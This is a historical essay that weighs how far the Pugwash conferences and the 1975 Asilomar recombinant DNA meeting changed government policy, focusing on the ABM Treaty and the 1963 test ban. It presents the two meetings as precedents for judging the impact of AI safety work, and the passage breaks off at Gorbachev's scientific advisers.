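# Pugwash and Asilomar as precedents for judging the impact of AI safety work

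## What Pugwash and Asilomar were, and what it means to say they made a difference

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are private international meetings, held since 1957, where scientists discuss how to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons. The Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules was a four-day meeting in California in February 1975. Biologists there discussed the risks of recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. The technique was then only a few years old. In both cases scientists tried to limit a danger that had come out of their own field. People who work on AI safety often cite both as precedents, but historians disagree about how much either changed what governments did.

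### Pugwash

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Pacific. The explosion was much larger than expected, and fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in supposedly safe waters. One of them died. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, describe the accident as the event that turned worldwide attention to fallout and the arms race. That December the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a BBC radio talk, "Man's Peril", which McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* presents as the starting point of what followed. On 9 July 1955, in London, Russell read out a statement signed by eleven people, including himself and Albert Einstein. Nine of them already held Nobel prizes.

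*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. It called on scientists to hold a conference and on governments to settle all their disputes peacefully. Its signatories wanted to abolish war. They would have welcomed an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons, but "only as a first step", because they expected both sides to start building bombs again as soon as a war broke out. Later arguments about Pugwash mostly concern treaties with far more modest aims.

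The conference took two years to arrange. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American steel magnate, paid for it and hosted it on his estate in the fishing village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met there, four of them from the Soviet Union. They aimed to influence governments, keep a channel open between scientists, and educate the public. A five-member Continuing Committee took charge of further meetings. Its central figure was the physicist Joseph Rotblat, a signatory of the manifesto, who served as secretary general from 1959 to 1973.

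*The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes in detail how the committee ran the meetings. The committee decided who came, often on a personal recommendation, and being invited one year did not guarantee another invitation. Participants attended as individuals. They read one another's papers beforehand and argued over them for three to five days, under a non-attribution rule that barred them from revealing outside the room who had said what. The committee picked good hotels and set aside small rooms for impromptu talks. It published a statement of findings after each meeting, but it hoped the more useful ideas would reach governments quietly, through participants with political contacts.

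From 1958 the committee also encouraged scientists to form national Pugwash groups. There were ten by 1962 and more than thirty by 1972. Each had considerable freedom within its own country but had to report to the committee every year. The groups' access to power varied enormously. Communist governments chose their own delegates, briefed them before a conference and debriefed them afterward, so an argument that a Soviet delegate heard could easily reach the Kremlin. Rotblat in Britain and the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch in the United States were political outsiders. The imbalance eased in the early 1960s, when the American and British governments began to see the conferences as useful and people close to both governments started to attend, including Henry Kissinger.

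Such meetings are an example of Track II diplomacy, meaning unofficial policy talks between people from rival countries who do not formally represent their governments. (Track I is the ordinary kind, between diplomats.) Track II is attractive because participants can try out ideas without committing anyone to them. Rotblat wrote around 1967 that Pugwash was a channel "through which ideas could be ventilated before they were taken up officially". The way the Soviet bloc picked its delegates raises questions about how unofficial Pugwash was. Kraft and colleagues cite Lawrence Scheinman, who doubted as early as 1971 that Pugwash consistently qualified as a non-governmental organisation.

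In 1995 Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize. Kraft and colleagues count the prize among the signs that Pugwash mattered politically. It is weak evidence of that, because in its *Press release* (1995) the Norwegian Nobel Committee honoured their "efforts to diminish the part played by nuclear arms" but named no treaty or government decision that would have been different without them.

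### Asilomar

The Asilomar story is much shorter. On 26 July 1974 the journal *Science* printed *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter from eleven American biologists, including Baltimore and Boyer, with Paul Berg as their chairman. They asked scientists throughout the world to join them in a moratorium (a voluntary halt) on two types of recombinant DNA experiment. They also asked the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that paid for most such research, to consider setting up an advisory committee, and they proposed an international meeting early the next year. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but every one of them complied.

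The meeting took place on 24–27 February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center in Pacific Grove. Like Pugwash, it was by invitation only, but unlike Pugwash, it let the press in. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants, 21 of them from the news media. Those present voted by a large majority that most of the research could go ahead under suitable precautions. On 23 June 1976 the NIH issued binding guidelines for the laboratories it funded, and noted in its announcement (NIH 1976) that the Asilomar recommendations would have permitted research under less strict conditions.

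### Four different claims

The counterfactual influence of an effort is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. For example, if villagers petition their council for a traffic light at a dangerous crossing and the council installs one a year later, whether the petition worked depends on what the council would have done if no one had signed, which nobody can observe.

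If the crossing injures two people a year without a light, and the light prevents both injuries and lasts thirty years, it spares sixty people. The petition deserves credit for all sixty only if it was a necessary cause, meaning that without it the village would never have had a light. A single document can disprove this, for instance a council budget from before the petition that already includes the light.

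If that budget exists and schedules the light for three years after the council actually installed it, the petition brought the installation forward and spared six people.

Or suppose there was no plan, but one councillor had nearly hit a cyclist at the crossing and was already pressing for a light. Perhaps the chance of getting one was 40% without the petition and 70% with it. The petition then raised the chance by 30 percentage points, which prevented 18 injuries on average. Other people contributed too, which is consistent with this claim.

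Another possibility is that the council would have done something about the crossing that year anyway, but would have chosen a speed bump instead of a light. In that case the petition changed what the council did, and its value is the difference between what a light achieves and what a speed bump would have achieved. That difference could be large or zero, or even negative if drivers speed up to beat the amber.

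A contributing cause is anything that made an outcome more likely, earlier or better, so claims about timing and content are both claims about contribution. But they need separate names because they require different evidence. A historian needs some idea of when governments would have signed a treaty without the scientists to show that they sped it up, and needs drafts of the treaty to show that they changed its content. "Pugwash helped to bring about the treaty" could mean any of these things. Some readers may take it to mean that there would have been no treaty without Pugwash, which is a much larger claim that the writer may not be able to defend.

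### How anyone could tell

Historians can't rerun the Cold War without Pugwash and have no comparison group, so they mostly fall back on process tracing, which means testing a causal claim in a single case by looking for evidence of each step between cause and outcome. For the petition, the steps might be that the clerk passed it to the councillors, they discussed it, and some of them changed their votes. If the minutes record a councillor saying that the petition changed her mind, that is strong evidence for the claim. If the council ordered the light a week before the petition arrived, the claim is false.

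The chain of influence is longer for Pugwash. A physicist makes an argument at a conference, a Soviet colleague accepts it and repeats it at home, an official with some power hears it, and policy changes. Kraft and Sachse explain that the middle of this chain is hard to document because Pugwash's leaders preferred to do business by word of mouth and were wary of putting anything sensitive on paper, and because many government files on nuclear policy remain classified. Missing records are therefore weaker evidence against Pugwash's influence than they would be for most organisations, though they are hardly evidence for it.

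Kraft and colleagues, following James Voorhees, distinguish direct influence on a government's policy from indirect influence on the climate of opinion in which governments make policy. They judge that Pugwash arguably had indirect influence and may have had direct influence. Two years later Kraft and Sachse were more guarded. They found both kinds difficult to establish, asked whether a friendship or a remark passed on third-hand should count as influence at all, and suggested that Pugwash's durability might be a better measure of its usefulness. Durability shows that people kept finding the meetings worth attending, but it doesn't show whether any government acted differently as a result.

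Asilomar's influence is easier to trace, at least at the start. The organisers taped the sessions and kept the working papers, and the NIH published its director's reasons for issuing the guidelines. The biologists' letter had asked for an NIH advisory committee, and such a committee drafted the guidelines. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) lists David Hogness, who had signed the letter, as a member of the committee. So there is little doubt that the scientists' effort contributed to the guidelines. But these records cannot show what the NIH would have done without the scientists, or whether the guidelines made anybody safer.

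A rival explanation is another cause that could have produced the outcome even if the effort being judged had never happened, as the councillor's near miss could have produced the traffic light. Process tracing is persuasive only if the historian looks as hard for the steps in the rival explanation as for those in the favoured one.

Pugwash's effect on arms control is hard to separate from the effects of the political conditions that allowed it to form. The conditions Kraft and colleagues list include the thaw in Soviet politics after Stalin's death in 1953 and secret government studies that had shown leaders how catastrophic a thermonuclear war would be. Either could also have pushed governments towards arms control without any help from scientists. If the thaw produced both the conferences and the treaties, the two would appear together in the record even if the conferences had done nothing.

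### Why people concerned with AI study the two cases

"Asilomar" has become something of a common noun. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* uses it for any process in which scientists call for a moratorium on their own research until they can meet to sort out the issues. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, drew up principles for AI at an invitation-only conference at Asilomar itself.

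Two organisations checked the history. One was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies the risks of advanced AI. People kept citing Asilomar as a success, and MIRI wanted to know whether the basic story was true. In its report, *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), Katja Grace began by asking how closely the biologists' situation resembled that of people preparing for AI. She used primary and secondary sources and four interviews, including one with Berg and one with David Baltimore, another organiser of the conference.

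Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, funded a review of the literature on Pugwash by the historian Paul Rubinson. Karnofsky (2019) introduced it on the funder's behalf in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*. The case interests donors because Pugwash spent so little. In 1963 the American Pugwash group thought it needed $50,000 for the year, which Karnofsky put at roughly half a million in today's money, and in most years it operated on about half that. If so small a sum helped produce agreements between superpowers, it was an extraordinary bargain. Karnofsky found the case for influence fairly strong, but noted that a literature review is not a detailed case study.

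### Three verdicts

Writers on both episodes tend to take one of three positions. Some hold that the scientists changed the outcome. For Pugwash, they point above all to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited weapons meant to destroy incoming nuclear missiles, and for Asilomar, to safer laboratories and research that resumed with the public's trust.

Others think the outcome would have been much the same without the conferences. On this view, governments had their own reasons to want arms control and found the scientists convenient, and the NIH, as the funder of the research, would have had to write some rules eventually.

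The remaining critics accept that the scientists had an effect, but dispute whether it made the danger smaller or larger. Some critics of Pugwash have portrayed scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. Critics of Asilomar argue that the biologists mainly secured their own freedom from outside regulation.

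## The case that Pugwash scientists made the 1972 missile treaty possible

In May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow, agreeing to leave almost all of their countries' territory undefended against nuclear missiles. The treaty allowed each country anti-missile weapons at only two sites, one protecting its capital and one protecting a field of missile silos. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each, and the limits lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. It was odd for the Soviet Union to want this treaty, because only ten years earlier it had begun to deploy interceptors around Moscow.

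In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives scientists much of the credit for the change. The book follows Soviet security policy from Khrushchev to Yeltsin, and concludes that international networks of scientists and activists sometimes had a crucial influence on it because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. His argument about the ABM Treaty has four steps and depends on all of them. American scientists decided that missile defences were dangerous. They convinced influential Soviet scientists of this at Pugwash conferences and at smaller meetings that grew out of them. The Soviet scientists took the argument to Soviet leaders, and it helped persuade those leaders to accept limits.

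### Why a missile defence could be dangerous

The Americans had two objections to a weapon that can only destroy other weapons, even though it sounds harmless. The objections are easiest to follow with invented numbers.

Suppose country A has 1,000 warheads and believes country B will never attack as long as 200 of them could get through. B then builds a defence that might stop 90% of them. A can now count on landing only 100. To get back to 200, it builds another 1,000 warheads, which costs less than B's defence did. B has gained nothing, and if the defence works less well than A feared, B is worse off than before.

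The other objection is that missile defences could make a first strike more likely in a crisis. Suppose B's interceptors can stop 150 warheads. If A attacks with all 1,000 of its warheads, 850 would still land. But if B strikes first and destroys 800 of them on the ground, A has only 200 left to fire back, and B can stop 150 of those, so only 50 would land. If both countries have such a defence, each has a reason to fire first, and each knows that the other does too.

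The first of these worries soon had a real example, which the physicist Frank von Hippel (2025) described to a Pugwash meeting in Hiroshima in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*. The Soviet Union built 64 interceptors around Moscow, and the United States responded by developing missiles with several warheads each and adding thousands of warheads to its arsenal.

American academics and government advisers worked out this reasoning in the United States. Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, describes them as an epistemic community, meaning a network of experts with a recognised claim to knowledge that policymakers need, who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, and a policy goal. One of them, Jerome Wiesner, had been staff director of the Gaither study, a government review of how the country could survive a nuclear attack. Its conclusions convinced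 him that protecting the American people in a global nuclear war was not really feasible. Around 1960 he took part in an arms control seminar run by Harvard and MIT, as did Henry Kissinger, the economist Thomas Schelling and the biochemist Paul Doty.

The first link is therefore well established, but Pugwash did not come up with the idea. The Americans arrived with a finished argument and spent several years trying to get the Soviets to accept it. People often recommend Track II talks for a different reason, which is that unofficial participants can invent solutions that diplomats would not.

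### How Soviet scientists changed their minds

The argument that missile defences encourage striking first was unfamiliar in Moscow in 1964. It gave Soviet military planners little reason for alarm, because they still wanted to be able to hit American forces first if an American attack seemed imminent. Even the Soviet participants in Pugwash did not at first accept that each side should be able to devastate the other in retaliation, according to *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019). The American participants had to work hard to persuade them.

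Pugwash held its twelfth conference in Udaipur, India, from 27 January to 1 February 1964, with 56 participants from 25 countries (Pugwash, 1964). In *Meeting Millionshchikov*, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann recalls presenting a paper there on the dangers of deploying missile defences around cities. His co-presenters were Jack Ruina, who had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and Carl Kaysen, who had just left his post as deputy to the president's national security adviser. Out of courtesy, they showed the paper to the Soviet delegation before anyone else. Given Ruina's and Kaysen's government experience, Soviet readers could reasonably have taken the paper as a clue to Washington's thinking, which may have made it more persuasive than the same argument from three professors without that experience.

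Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, headed the Soviet Pugwash group. Accounts of his views vary, but they suggest that he was deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year, after seeing American scientists again at informal meetings. Two Americans who saw him before and after those meetings believed the meetings had changed his mind. This is the closest Evangelista's account comes to direct evidence of persuasion. A statement by Millionshchikov from that time would strengthen it, since both witnesses were American and a Soviet delegate had reasons to seem agreeable.

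*Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989) also names Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion programme, as a convert. According to von Hippel, American scientists were already proposing a treaty to limit missile defences in 1964, and Artsimovich and Millionshchikov then helped persuade the Soviet government to support one. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, by the diplomat Yuri Nazarkin (2021), also dates the start of the Soviet-American dialogue on missile defence to 1964, but that date doesn't show whether scientists or officials started it.

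Much of the persuading happened outside the main conferences. At the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow, participants suggested a separate study group for the two superpowers. Doty and Millionshchikov chaired the resulting Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, which met from 1961 to 1975, usually around Pugwash meetings. In the early 1960s the State Department barred advisers to the American arms control agency from pursuing such contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. Evangelista's evidence suggests that the extra meetings were crucial, because sceptics needed to hear the argument several times from people they had come to trust.

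Pugwash mostly deserves credit for what happened at other meetings. In 1957 Soviet and American scientists had almost no other opportunity to discuss nuclear policy, and many of them got to know each other at the conferences. But some of the lobbying was only loosely connected with Pugwash. Jeremy Stone, later executive director of the Federation of American Scientists, went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for an ABM treaty, according to *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* in Physics Today.

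Von Hippel (2013) also cites a letter that a committee of Soviet scientists wrote to American colleagues in the 1980s. The committee recalled that American physicists had played key roles in convincing senior Soviet physicists that missile defences would be futile, because fairly simple countermeasures could defeat them, and counterproductive, because they would set off a race between offence and defence. The committee dated this to the late 1960s, not 1964, which fits a process that began with a few people and went on for years. The Soviet scientists were asking whether the Americans still held the same view, so they had some reason to be generous about the past. Still, it is useful to have Soviet scientists say that their side had changed its mind.

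Soviet scientists might have changed their views without the meetings. They could read American journals and Soviet analyses of the American debate. Evangelista found Soviet citizens who had turned against missile defence after reading American arguments and thinking the matter over, and some of them had never been to a Pugwash meeting. But they seem to have been unusually independent people. Americans also wrote their articles to convince other Americans, and mostly explained why missile defence was bad for the United States. An American physicist at a conference could explain why it was bad for the Soviet Union, answer objections, and come back the next year to try again. Without the meetings, the argument would probably have reached fewer senior Soviet scientists, and reached them later.

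### From the scientists to the leadership

A handful of people made Soviet arms control policy, chiefly Brezhnev, the prime minister Alexei Kosygin and the members of a commission on arms control. Some Pugwash scientists had connections to this group, as did their superiors in the Academy of Sciences, whom the leaders greatly respected. In *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, Evangelista (2023) contrasts this with the United States, where scientists had to compete with other groups for access. He can credit a few dozen scientists with so much because, although hardly anyone outside the Soviet government could get a hearing, those who did might have to convince only a few people.

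It is much harder to show that the scientists used their access. Evangelista was able to work in the Moscow archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Foreign Ministry and the Communist Party's Central Committee, but there is very little evidence that scientists appealed directly to leaders about missile defence. Soviet secrecy may explain the gap, but this is the evidence a sceptic would look for first.

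Evangelista does have evidence that the government was following the discussions. At a conference in 1967, members of the Soviet delegation disagreed openly, with a leading scientist speaking in favour of limiting missile defences and a military official speaking against it. The scientist was probably giving his own opinion, since delegates who were only reciting instructions would presumably have agreed with each other. Political leaders in Moscow learned of the dispute, so they knew that their experts were divided. This doesn't establish whether anything the scientist said led them to side with him.

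In December 1967 Soviet officials sat in on a meeting of the bilateral study group. The National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, holds an American participant's report of what appears to be the same meeting. Millionshchikov opened the meeting on 28 December. The Soviet side had proposed the agenda, which included ways to reduce missile defences and keep them "thin". The Soviet participants were therefore asking to discuss limits in front of their own officials nearly two years before official arms talks began. The agenda could reflect the scientists' influence, but it would look the same if the Soviet government was already interested and had sent them to find out what the Americans would accept.

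Arguments made at Pugwash had at least one other route to the Soviet leadership, because a Soviet participant was a KGB agent and could have reported on the discussions directly. Nobody has found evidence that the two governments also used the conferences to tell each other about their plans for missile defence, which is another supposed benefit of Track II talks.

The Soviet government's language also suggests that the scientists had some influence. In public, and in private messages to the Americans, Soviet officials eventually justified limits by saying that missile defences could be destabilising. The American scientists had been making this argument since 1964, so somebody had clearly explained it to the officials. But diplomats who want a deal will often use the other side's reasons, whether or not they believe them.

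In September 1972, four months after the signing, Millionshchikov drafted a report to the Academy's governing body on fifteen years of Pugwash. Evangelista quotes his claim that governments had taken up several Pugwash proposals and used them in working out treaties. Millionshchikov listed the ABM Treaty among these. His claim deserves some weight because he was the man best placed to know and was not writing for Western readers. It doesn't deserve a lot, because he was trying to justify continued government support for his own organisation. He also listed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the partial test ban, the seabed treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the SALT I agreement on offensive missiles, and the length of this list suggests that he may have overstated Pugwash's influence.

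The Pugwash scientists are more likely to have swayed the Soviet decision on missile defence than to have changed Soviet nuclear strategy as a whole, though some writers suspect they influenced both. The historian David Holloway has described how the strategy shifted during the 1960s from planning to strike before the Americans could to making sure that Soviet forces could retaliate. Anyone who accepted the newer strategy would be much more open to the case against missile defence. The president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, who presumably discussed arms control with the Pugwash scientists, argued for deterrence at an important meeting on offensive forces. But much of the pressure for the new strategy came from the military, and there are several other explanations for the shift.

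Evangelista bases his conclusion on how well these pieces fit together. The conferences were well known, the Soviet participants had prestige and connections, and Soviet leaders began to use the Americans' argument while the scientists were promoting it. He also considers the leaders' other reasons for limiting missile defences and finds none of them decisive. Without that comparison, the case would rest on little more than opportunity and timing. In a review of *Unarmed Forces*, Abrams (2001) praised the book for testing the role of groups like Pugwash against alternative explanations throughout.

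The German political scientist Bernd Kubbig had already reached a similar conclusion in the report *Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig, 1996). In a later article, *Kommunikatoren im Kalten Krieg* (Kubbig, 1998), he drew on sources that nobody had systematically examined before and concluded that Pugwash was historically significant as a place to communicate but had limitations. He credits Pugwash and the study group with a major contribution to two achievements: the Soviet Union adopted the American scientists' general approach to arms control, and the Americans brought about "a radical change in the Moscow leadership's position" on missile defence.

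That last claim is at least as strong as Evangelista's. Kubbig is more careful about the treaty itself, saying that the scientists did much to lay its intellectual, conceptual and political foundations. One can agree with that and still think that the treaty would have been signed without their work.

### Other reasons for Moscow to sign

Brezhnev and Kosygin badly wanted some kind of arms control agreement to improve relations with the United States. Evangelista himself accepts that this was a major reason they were willing to limit missile defences. He also lists general pressures for restraint, including the cost of the arms race, the memory of the Second World War and a rough balance between the two arsenals. None of these explains very well why the leaders chose to limit missile defence in particular. If they had thought that a shield would work, giving it up would have been a large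 sacrifice for better relations.

Soviet leaders may have already given up on missile defence. By the early 1970s several Soviet projects had failed, and some internal assessments had concluded that the technology was unworkable. If the leaders agreed, they gave up almost nothing by signing a treaty. The terms fit this explanation fairly well. According to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, the Soviet Union was building its Moscow site when the treaty was signed and had no interest in a site to protect missiles. The United States was building a site to protect missiles near Grand Forks, and Congress had little interest in paying for one around Washington. So each country kept the system it was already building and gave up the one it didn't much want.

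Soviet leaders' doubts about the technology, however, may have come partly from the scientists. Half of the Americans' argument to their Soviet colleagues was that missile defences would not work, because an attacker could defeat them with relatively simple countermeasures. If Soviet leaders heard this from Artsimovich or Millionshchikov and believed it, Pugwash influenced them even if they never cared about strategic stability. Only doubts that came from failed tests and from engineers with no connection to Pugwash support the rival explanation. The surviving evidence isn't enough to separate these doubts from those that came through Pugwash, or even to say for certain how pessimistic the leaders were.

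American officials are another possible source of the argument. Adler's account is often cited in support of the scientists, but it can also be used against Pugwash. It credits experts in the United States with developing the idea, which the American government then selected as the basis for negotiations. The idea spread to the Soviet Union, and the treaty made it permanent. But once the American government had adopted the idea, its negotiators would have explained it to Soviet leaders whether or not any scientists had met in Udaipur. Official talks before and during the negotiations probably did add to Soviet support for limits.

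A supporter of Pugwash can reply that the scientists mattered because they made the American government's proposal believable. Soviet leaders had good reason to suspect a trick when American officials told them that defending their own cities was a bad idea. They would naturally have asked their own scientists, and some of the most senior had by then spent several years discussing the question with Americans they trusted. This is plausible, but there is no document in which a Soviet leader says anything like it.

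The treaty also required an American government willing to sign it. Von Hippel attributes that willingness to opposition in the suburbs, where residents objected to the US Army's decision to put nuclear-armed interceptors near big cities. Congress began to listen to scientists who said that the system would be too easy to neutralise. In his telling, this forced Nixon to trade the American system for limits on the Soviet one. Scientists were important here too, but as domestic critics backed by an angry public. The White House also did not simply adopt their theory. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration combined disarmament and stability, two purposes a scientist at Pugwash would have recognised, with a third, which was to gain an advantage over the Soviet Union.

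### Whether the scientists were necessary

Much of the disagreement is about what Soviet leaders believed about missile defence technology when they settled their negotiating position. All their technical advisers may have become pessimistic about it. If so, the leaders could have a diplomatic success with little disruption to their military plans, and would have agreed to limits whether or not anyone had convinced them that missile defences were destabilising.

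Evangelista argues instead that there was still considerable optimism in Moscow about missile defences. If so, the desire for an agreement would probably not have been enough. The leaders needed a reason to give up something they thought might work, and the scientists' warning about stability was the best one available. The evidence does not clearly favour either account, so the case for influence is much stronger at the second link of the chain than at the last two.

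Even if Evangelista's reading is right, there might still have been a treaty without Pugwash. The scientists may have been necessary only for the Soviet negotiators to propose extensive limits on missile defence themselves and to be enthusiastic about getting them. Otherwise, the Americans might have proposed similar limits, and the Soviets might have accepted them as part of a bargain without giving up their hopes for the technology. That agreement would probably have been harder to reach, but as long as it was possible, the scientists contributed to the treaty without being necessary for it.

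The scientists also could not have produced the treaty alone. Turning a shared interest in limits into a text that both governments would sign took two and a half years of formal negotiations and a secret channel between Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. By the time the scientists' advice could have mattered, Soviet leaders were already inclined to favour an agreement, so the advice can at most have made a likely decision more likely. How much more likely depends on which account of the leaders' beliefs is right.

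The argument also covers only one of the two agreements that Nixon and Brezhnev signed that day. The other was an interim agreement that limited offensive missiles. Pugwash probably had little to do with it, although those limits may have mattered more to the arms race than the treaty's limits on missile defences.

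## The case that scientists helped bring the 1963 test ban and Gorbachev's change of policy

Supporters of Pugwash make two more large claims, about events before and after the ABM Treaty. The first concerns the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963. It outlawed nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. British Pugwash (2025) includes it among the treaties for which the conferences are "widely credited with laying the foundations". The second concerns the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who in the late 1980s halted Soviet nuclear tests for a year and a half, agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and promised to pull tank divisions out of Eastern Europe.

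Scientists contributed to both the 1963 test ban and Gorbachev's change of policy. Pugwash's share of that contribution is harder to judge, because protesters and other scientists' organisations were pressing for the same changes, and the governments had their own reasons for making them.

### Fallout

Nuclear tests in the open air throw radioactive dust high into the atmosphere, and it falls in other countries too. After the Castle Bravo accident of 1954, Britain's political and scientific establishment maintained that this fallout did not seriously threaten health. Rotblat, who was researching the question, publicly disagreed. Testing was on the agenda of the first Pugwash conference.

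In the review forum by Evangelista and colleagues, the historian John Krige suggested looking for Pugwash's influence in how the group's emphasis on fallout affected the drafting and signing of the 1963 treaty. He pointed out that even the State Department's short history of the treaty links its origins to public attention to fallout. The treaty's preamble supports this link, since it lists ending radioactive contamination of the environment among the signatories' aims.

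But alarm over fallout came before Pugwash and helped to produce it. Women in Japan started a petition against the bomb after Castle Bravo, before the first Pugwash conference, and 32 million people eventually signed it. If alarm over fallout explains the treaty, the scientists who measured fallout and explained it to the public deserve some credit, but mostly for work they did outside Pugwash.

### Black boxes

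Pugwash has a better documented claim to have influenced another part of the test ban talks, the dispute over inspections. A ban on all tests needed a way to detect violations, and underground tests were the hardest to detect because a distant seismograph can't always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. Western governments wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but Moscow suspected that they wanted to send spies. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three inspections in August 1960, while the United States suggested twenty, and withdrew its offer in November 1961.

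Pugwash held two conferences in England in August and September 1962, as the physicist Freeman Dyson recorded in *Pugwash 1962* (1962). Three American and three Soviet scientists who attended that year proposed a compromise. Unmanned stations with sealed recording equipment would stand in the main earthquake zones, and outsiders would supervise the equipment and the collection of data. If stations abroad picked up 100 doubtful tremors a year in the Soviet Union, for example, and these "black boxes", being closer, showed that 70 were earthquakes, only 30 would remain in doubt, and the Soviet government could expect fewer visits from inspectors.

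On 22 November the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, answered a question about the boxes in Parliament. Hansard's *HC Deb 22 November 1962 vol 667 cc1399-401* (1962) records his reply that they had limitations and could not remove the need for verification, but that any idea that might narrow the gap deserved careful consideration. Hansard's *HC Deb 19 December 1962 vol 669 c183W* (1962) shows that by 19 December the Soviet government was itself proposing three black boxes on its territory, with access for international personnel. This is unusually good evidence of influence, because six scientists at a Pugwash conference had made a specific and rather odd proposal, and a superpower was proposing it in negotiations within about four months.

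The boxes only weakly support the case that Pugwash helped bring the 1963 treaty, because they were a solution to the problem of underground tests, which the treaty permits. Washington regarded them as a supplement to inspections, according to a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, and in January 1963 it asked for eight to ten inspections. *Towards a Test Ban*, in The Harvard Crimson, reported that by March the two governments were deadlocked, with Moscow offering three inspections and Washington asking for seven. They never agreed on a number, and reached a treaty that summer by leaving underground tests out of it.

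American officials were also reconsidering, without any help from Pugwash, how much monitoring they needed. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks, the American negotiator Arthur Dean reportedly told the press when he arrived in Geneva in July 1962 that new research might make monitoring stations inside the Soviet Union unnecessary. This was before either of that year's Pugwash conferences. Washington corrected him the same day.

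Rotblat came to doubt that monitoring had been the real obstacle. In *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994*, a transcript published by the sociologist Metta Spencer, he calls an argument over the number of inspections "purely a power thing" and says that the US Senate would never have agreed. If he was right, seismographs could not have saved the full ban, though they may have helped a little by giving the two sides something to discuss over the winter.

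### Why Khrushchev signed in 1963

In February 1960 the United States proposed a treaty that would begin by ending atmospheric tests, and the Soviet Union refused. So the main puzzle about the 1963 test ban is why Nikita Khrushchev accepted something close to what he had already turned down.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the obvious explanation for the test ban. It brought Kennedy and Khrushchev close enough to nuclear war to want a visible agreement, and a partial test ban was easy to agree on. The treaty required little of either country, since both could go on developing weapons through underground tests, and did. It also put pressure on countries that had not yet tested a bomb, such as China. ADST's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), which draws on interviews with American diplomats, notes that the American, British and Soviet governments signed only 21 days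 after the final talks began, following nearly a decade of deliberation. That pace suggests that the leaders had already decided to reach an agreement.

The historian Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the movement against nuclear weapons, gives public protest the most credit. In *The Power of Protest* (2004) he quotes Eisenhower complaining that testing was "not evil" but that people had come to believe it was. He also cites the minutes of a November 1961 meeting at which Kennedy doubted that domestic politics would ever allow the United States to test in Nevada again. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said that the treaty "was achieved primarily by world opinion". Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, gave most of the credit to two American protest groups, the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) and Women Strike for Peace. Wiesner's view is stronger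 evidence than Bundy's, because he was a leading arms control scientist and might have been expected to credit other scientists.

Kennedy used a protest leader, rather than a scientist, as an unofficial go-between. He asked Norman Cousins, the co-chair of SANE, to use a meeting with Khrushchev to make a treaty easier to reach.

Protest explains why the Western governments agreed to the treaty better than why the Soviet government did. The Soviet government did not answer to voters, and it had resumed testing in 1961 despite world opinion. The treaty banned the tests that spread the most fallout, which may reflect pressure from protesters. But each side could also detect those tests without sending inspectors, so the governments may simply have banned what they could check.

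Some participants in the negotiations credited Pugwash directly, according to Karnofsky, who found their statements in Rubinson's review. A negotiator could believe both that the conferences helped and that protest or fear of war mattered more. Pugwash was probably a minor cause of the 1963 treaty. The evidence is weaker than for the ABM Treaty, where the scientists were at least arguing about the weapons that the treaty limited.

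### Gorbachev's advisers

In the 1980s, some of the Soviet scientists advised Gorbachev. He had spent most of his career as a party official in a farming region, and knew little about nuclear weapons when he took power in March 1985. The historian Vladislav Zubok writes in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* that after the Geneva summit that November, Gorbachev brought three academics into his inner circle: the physicists Yevgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, and Georgii Arbatov, a specialist on the United States. Velikhov and Arbatov had both attended Pugwash conferences. Velikhov also led the committee of Soviet scientists that had written to American colleagues about missile defence in 1983.

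The Americans who went to Moscow to meet that committee did not know how well placed he was. Frank von Hippel recalls in *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (Kurokawa and von Hippel, 2021), "We hoped they were influential but we didn't know."

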